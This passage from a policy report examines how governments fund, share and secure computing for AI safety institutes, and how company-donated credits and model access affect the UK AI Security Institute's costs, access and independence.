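enough to keep all 38,000 accelerators busy for about three years. The government has given some developers of Indian models larger subsidies, so the money may not last that long.

This table shows how far each programme separates its costs. All the amounts are planned or approved, and may differ from what governments actually spend.

| Programme | Purchase | Operation | Support staff | Help for users |
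|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AIRR computer | £750 million, with data center | No amount set | No amount set | Free time |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750 million for purchase and five years' operation | Included | Not given separately | Free time for most academic users |
| NAIRR | Paid by agencies and partners | Paid by agencies and partners | $35 million over five years, with other central services | Free time |
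| JUPITER | €273 million, with maintenance | Most of the other €227 million | Not given separately | Free time for public research |
| Canada | Up to C$1 billion for public machines | Not given separately | Not given separately | Up to C$300 million for companies |
| India | Private companies pay | Included in the hourly price | Included in the hourly price | Up to 40% of the price for most users |

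India's approach makes running costs hard to overlook, because a provider that left electricity or engineers out of its prices would lose money. By contrast, a government that buys its own machine can leave those costs for a later budget.

### What happens when the money covers only part of the cost?

In October 2023 the UK government chose the University of Edinburgh to host an £800 million exascale computer but did not budget for it. A new government shelved the project in August 2024, along with £500 million for AIRR. It kept another £300 million for AIRR that was already funded, according to The Herald. By then the university had spent £31 million on a building for the machine, Data Center Dynamics reported. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) quotes the science secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the project "did not exist in the first place" because his predecessors had never allocated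 money to it.

The government reversed its decision on the Edinburgh supercomputer in June 2025 (Villegas, 2025, *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project*). The new budget of up to £750 million is smaller but more realistic. It covers building the computer, running it for five years, and a reserve for unexpected costs, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The machine will cost about ten times as much to build and maintain as ARCHER2, the computer it replaces, and could use up to eight times as much electricity.

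The delay still leaves researchers with a gap in service. In March 2026 the National Audit Office expected ARCHER2 to close that November and its successor to start in December 2027, at least 13 months later. UKRI planned to fund some smaller systems to fill part of the gap. The gap would probably have been longer if the university had not already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection, since a new one can take several years.

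Edinburgh had no money for either the purchase or the running costs. A research aircraft is a closer example of an institution paying for equipment it could not afford to keep using. UKRI's Infrastructure Fund pays to build and upgrade facilities but not to operate them, which is the job of UKRI's research councils. By December 2025 UKRI had spent £46 million of a £49 million budget on upgrading the aircraft. Two months later it decided to stop paying for flights, partly because the responsible council would have had to make large cuts to other research. The upgrade was also late, and UKRI doubted the aircraft's value.

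UKRI chose to put purchase and operation in different funds, and could choose differently. The Treasury's rules on capital and resource spending don't explain this separation, because all of UKRI's spending counts as capital, even day-to-day maintenance, as the National Audit Office points out.

AIRR's new computer could run into the same difficulty, because DSIT said only that it "may" add money for operation to the £750 million. The finished machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts. At an assumed 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, running at full power all year would cost

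20,000 kW × 8,760 hours × £0.20 = £35 million,

or £53 million at 30 megawatts. Over five years the electricity would cost £175 million to £263 million, about a quarter to a third of the build budget. Whoever hosts the machine will want to know who pays that bill before agreeing.

Engineers and support staff would cost much less than the machine. Forty people at £100,000 each would cost £4 million a year, while the machine's purchase cost is £150 million a year if it lasts five years. If the staff kept it busy for an extra 5% of the time, they would add £7.5 million worth of use a year, so cutting their jobs to save money would be a mistake.

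Even a facility with enough money may be unable to hire these people. The UK's National Quantum Computing Centre has struggled to recruit and keep staff, partly because of competition and partly because its parent council froze hiring for a year from September 2024. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federal laboratory and lists the cost of staff to support large computers separately from the cost of the computers. Other governments could usefully do the same in their budgets.

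### Is sharing worth the wait?

The best argument for sharing is that one institute can use the hours another leaves idle. The institute in the earlier example needed 64 accelerators for only 23% of the year, too little to justify buying them. Four such institutes could share one cluster and use it 92% of the time, provided no two needed it at the same time. But safety institutes often want to test the same new model in the same week, so they would do better to share with researchers whose work can wait, such as people training small models for a paper.

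High utilisation also makes queues much longer. In a simple queue where one job runs at a time, and jobs arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

wait = average job length × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. If the average job takes six hours, users wait 14 hours when the machine is busy 70% of the time, 54 hours at 90% and 114 hours at 95%. A real cluster runs many jobs at once, so waits are usually shorter, but they also rise steeply as the machine fills up. A manager whose performance depends only on utilisation has a reason to let the queue grow. DSIT's roadmap criticised earlier British allocation for this, saying it had put keeping machines busy ahead of the value of the results.

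A large buyer should also get better prices. India's estimated full price of ₹108 an hour is about $1.15, less than half of what specialist companies charged for an H100 in October 2026. This is only weak evidence of bargaining power, because India agreed its prices earlier and the ₹108 average includes cheaper chips. The UK's £150 million purchase of new types of chip is more ambitious. This industrial policy could give suppliers a reason to develop products for public research, but users will lose time if the chips turn out to be hard to program.

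Allocation rules can be a bigger obstacle than the queue. Academic reviewers expect a research question, a plan and an estimate of computing hours, and they usually hope for published results. A safety institute may not know which model it will test next month, and its agreement with a developer may forbid it to name the model in an application. Its evaluators might need ten times as many hours as they planned if the first results are alarming. Projects that use up their award normally have to apply again. That rule is reasonable for a doctoral student, but it doesn't suit an institute that has just found a dangerous capability.

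### Fast access and isolation

Unlike most users of a shared facility, a safety institute needs to start large jobs without notice and keep other users from accessing its data and models.

NSF planned for its Texas facility to provide "urgent computing" for emergencies that need immediate access, and DSIT promised in its roadmap to use AIRR quickly in public health and security crises. But testing a new model before its release may not count as an emergency, so AISI's guaranteed access matters more to it than either promise.

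The cheapest way to give an institute fast access is to let other users run jobs on its accelerators until it needs them. The scheduler then stops those jobs, which restart later from their last saved point. If an institute reserved 256 accelerators and used them 40% of the time, 1.35 million GPU-hours a year, worth $2.7 million at $2 an hour, would go unused without other users. The facility could recover most of that time by running other users' jobs, though those users would have to accept interruptions.

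That solution conflicts with the need for isolation. If an institute is working on a model whose developer has removed the safeguards, it may need accelerators, storage and network connections that nobody else uses, as well as administrators with security clearance. Running a start-up's job on the same hardware an hour earlier adds risk, even if the facility wipes the memory and disks in between. An institute with very sensitive work therefore has to leave some accelerators idle.

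Public facilities may not be secure enough even for less sensitive tests. DSIT will consider hosts for the new AIRR computer if they plan to obtain the required security certificates by December 2028, but the first part of the machine should open early that year. The certificates cover general information security and would not by themselves allow classified work. Early access could therefore help AISI study public models months before the machine is suitable for research on confidential ones.

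An institute that keeps its confidential work on its own small machine could still negotiate the right to take over shared accelerators for everything else. The agreement with the facility should specify how many accelerators the institute can have, how soon and for how long, and who decides when two users urgently need the same accelerators. The institute could test the agreement once or twice a year by requesting the accelerators without warning.

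## What happens when AI companies supply the computing?

Whether an institute owns, rents or shares a cluster, it needs the developers' cooperation to run the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights. Some of these companies also offer credits, machine time or money. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, is due to get up to £200 million in resources from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is putting in, but none of it is cash. Companies can also withdraw what they supply, as AISI found in September 2026.

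### What companies contribute

| Contribution | Example | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | OpenAI and Anthropic models for AISI | Tests of that company's models |
| Model credits | OpenAI and Anthropic, for the biosecurity lab | Use of that company's models |
| Cloud credits | Amazon, up to £5 million for AISI's Alignment Project | Machines rented from Amazon |
| Machine time | Nvidia, $250 million over five years for UK safety research | Work on any model whose weights are available |
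| Money | OpenAI, £5.6 million for the Alignment Project | Salaries, machines or other research costs |

Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth of computing capacity from UK cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). This capacity can't be used to pay researchers' salaries. It also adds nothing to the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because it goes to academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents, as The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports.

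### Why a cluster is no substitute for access

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, and the evaluator only sends text and gets text back. An institute cannot run the model on its own accelerators, however many it has, unless the developer hands over the weights. Even if the institute could afford to train a similar model, tests of that model would reveal little about the one the public will use.

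Downloadable models are a partial substitute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. They are good enough for a lot of research, but not for warning a government about a new model. One OpenAI model failed in every attack on AISI's hardest simulated network, while two later ones succeeded in every attempt they completed.

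A developer could copy its model weights to an institute's own cluster, and then the institute's hardware would matter. But the developer would risk the theft of its most valuable asset, and the institute would need security good enough to prevent that.

Evaluators also need access that ordinary customers don't get and that no computing budget could buy. For joint work with the US center, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

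The tokens themselves matter less, at least to AISI, which could pay for even the $3.9 million testing campaign estimated earlier. Free tokens are worth much more to the US center, whose budget is far smaller.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research on making AI systems behave as intended. When the project launched in July 2025, the UK government promised up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits alongside the grants, as well as investment from private funders for companies working on the problem (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

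The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists itself, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, UKRI and ARIA among the public backers. The corporate backers are Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the philanthropic backers include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. The launch announcement and those of February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, give separate amounts only for OpenAI and Amazon.

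OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the total and almost half of the £12 million added in February. If the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, the two companies provided up to

(£5.6 million + £5 million) ÷ £27 million = 39%.

If the credits are extra, the share is 33%. Either figure could understate the companies' share, since Microsoft and Anthropic also contributed. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply some of the computing.

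According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied. AISI shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals before 60 received grants. The average grant was about £450,000, so OpenAI's money could fund about 12. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support.

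Running such a fund takes staff time, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff by becoming a research funder. The cost is probably modest. If each application took three hours to assess and each shortlisted application took another 20, the work would total about 4,400 hours, or less than a year's work for three people. At the cost of an AISI researcher's time, that would be about £350,000, or 1.3% of the fund.

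A bigger weakness is that the fund may not last. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants in the summer of 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so this isn't evidence that a donor pulled out. A laboratory that had kept a researcher on in the hope of a second grant would have had to pay the salary from other funds.

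### The biosecurity lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. It is backed by up to £300 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

| Contributor | What it promised | Form |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million, plus access to its most capable relevant models | Compute and model credits |
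| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration and possibly model access | No value given |
| Basecamp Research, a UK company | Its biology models and expertise | No value given |

OpenAI's £100 million consists entirely of credits. Anthropic's figure seems to include staff time for technical support as well, but the Cabinet Office does not break it down. It also does not give the prices used to calculate either figure or the period they cover. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that no period was announced for the public £100 million either.

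The public money therefore has to pay for almost all the staff. If all the contributions were spread over five years, the lab would have £20 million in public funding and up to £40 million in credits and support each year. Half of the public money would employ 80 people at £125,000 each. At the Claude Opus price used earlier, £40 million of credits would pay for about 63,000 agent tasks a year, if each task used a billion tokens and was equivalent to roughly a week of expert work. Each member of staff would have to set and check three or four tasks every working day.

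Some uses need less supervision, such as searching automatically through millions of possible drug molecules. Even so, the lab may run short of staff long before it uses up its credits. The government hopes to attract more philanthropic money, which would probably be worth more to the lab than another £100 million of model use.

### What is £100 million of credits worth?

Companies have a reason to value their gifts at list price, because it makes them look as generous as possible. A better estimate of the value to the institute is

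face value × share used × (1 − discount a large customer would get).

If an institute used 70% of £100 million in credits, and a customer of that size could normally negotiate 30% off, the gift would be worth £49 million. If the institute would have bought only half of that use with its own money, the gift frees only £24.5 million for other things. The cost to the donor is different again. If running the models costs 40% of the list price, the donor spends £28 million. (All these percentages are invented.)

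The stated value of donated machine time can also exceed what it costs to provide. Nvidia's pledge averages $50 million a year, which would rent about 2,080 H100s or 530 of the newer B300s all year at the prices given earlier. Owning and running 530 B300s would cost roughly $16 million a year, about a third of that amount. Researchers who would otherwise have rented the chips at full price gain $50 million worth of computing a year, but a government shouldn't count the pledge as $50 million a year in cash.

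A company that donates credits for its own models can later shrink the gift by raising its prices. An agreement should therefore fix the number of tokens or GPU-hours, or at least the price, and say when unused credits expire. The institute can then report what it used separately from what it spent.

### When access stops

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and for most of its history it did not need it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

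Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Washington had already taken a similar step on 12 June, when the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

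The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the White House had reversed its position by 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from when the request became public. It lasted at least 32 days if counted from 9 September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its model. AISI's staff could have done other work during that month, but they could not have recovered the chance to find a dangerous flaw before the model's release.

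The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when asked whether the new arrangement would last (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

Institutes are usually advised to have several suppliers. That helps if one company changes its mind or goes bankrupt, but it would have done little here, because the same government made the same request to both companies. A reserve of public money can replace lost credits, and AISI could easily afford one big enough for a year of tests, but the money can't buy a model that nobody will sell. The biosecurity lab could not replace £200 million of credits from its £100 million, so it should avoid building its work around one company's model.

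A legal right of access is stronger. The EU AI Office has had one since August 2026, and giving AISI the same would require legislation. The House of Commons science committee has pressed the government on this, asking in a letter whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering legal requirements. But a British law could not cancel an American export order, and a company facing both might not sell the model in Britain. Access rights are most effective with companies that want to sell in the country, but Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to selected US organisations.

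### Can an institute test its own suppliers?

Free access for testing raises little concern about a developer's influence. The developer benefits too, because AISI tells it about weaknesses it can fix, and testing requires access just as a restaurant inspection requires entry to the kitchen. Credits for an institute's other work are a more serious concern, because the institute would suffer if a donor annoyed by a harsh report withdrew them.

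AISI accepted OpenAI's £5.6 million in February and later that year published its finding that those two OpenAI models could break into its hardest network. This record is reassuring so far, but less than it seems, because a company may not mind a report that its model is extremely capable. Publishing a finding that the company's safeguards don't work would be a better test of AISI's independence.

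The main safeguard is the right to publish. A reasonable agreement gives the developer a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, to correct errors and point out trade secrets, and longer if it has to fix a vulnerability. It doesn't let the developer block the report. The biosecurity lab needs the same terms because its remit covers biological risks that AI makes worse. Testing its donors' models isn't among its first tasks, but it may one day find that a donor's model adds to these risks.

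Influence over research topics is harder to detect, because a donor can have it without a vote on grants if researchers choose questions that fit the credits on offer. OpenAI wrote that independent researchers often struggle to do research that depends on leading models and a lot of computing, and that they are well placed for conceptual and theoretical work. The Alignment Project's grants do include a good deal of mathematics and economics. This may be a sensible division of labour, and AISI chose broad topics before OpenAI joined, but it leaves many of the most revealing experiments to the companies. When the project began, City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted how much a voluntary coalition could do while access to the strongest systems was largely under private control. Cash, or credits that work on any company's models,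 would leave researchers freer to choose their topics.

Individuals can also have conflicts of interest. One of the project's advisers, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. The Commons committee's letter raised a conflict of interest at ARIA, which also funds the project. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay at ARIA. Ties to non-profits can create conflicts too. LawZero, a non-profit founded by another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, won one of the 60 grants. None of this shows that anyone influenced a decision, and a field this small would lose much of its expertise if it excluded everyone with a connection. The fund could publish its advisers' interests and exclude advisers from decisions that affect their own organisations.

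A more thorough remedy is to make every large developer pay a fee into a common fund that a public body spends on testing, so that no developer could reward or punish the institute for a particular report. Britain's financial regulator already gets its money from fees on the firms it supervises. The $3.9 million testing campaign, split equally among five developers, would cost each $780,000 a year, less than 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. But a compulsory fee would need a law, and companies that pay for a regulator tend to lobby over the size of its budget. If Parliament does legislate, it should establish the right of access first, because AISI can already afford the tokens.
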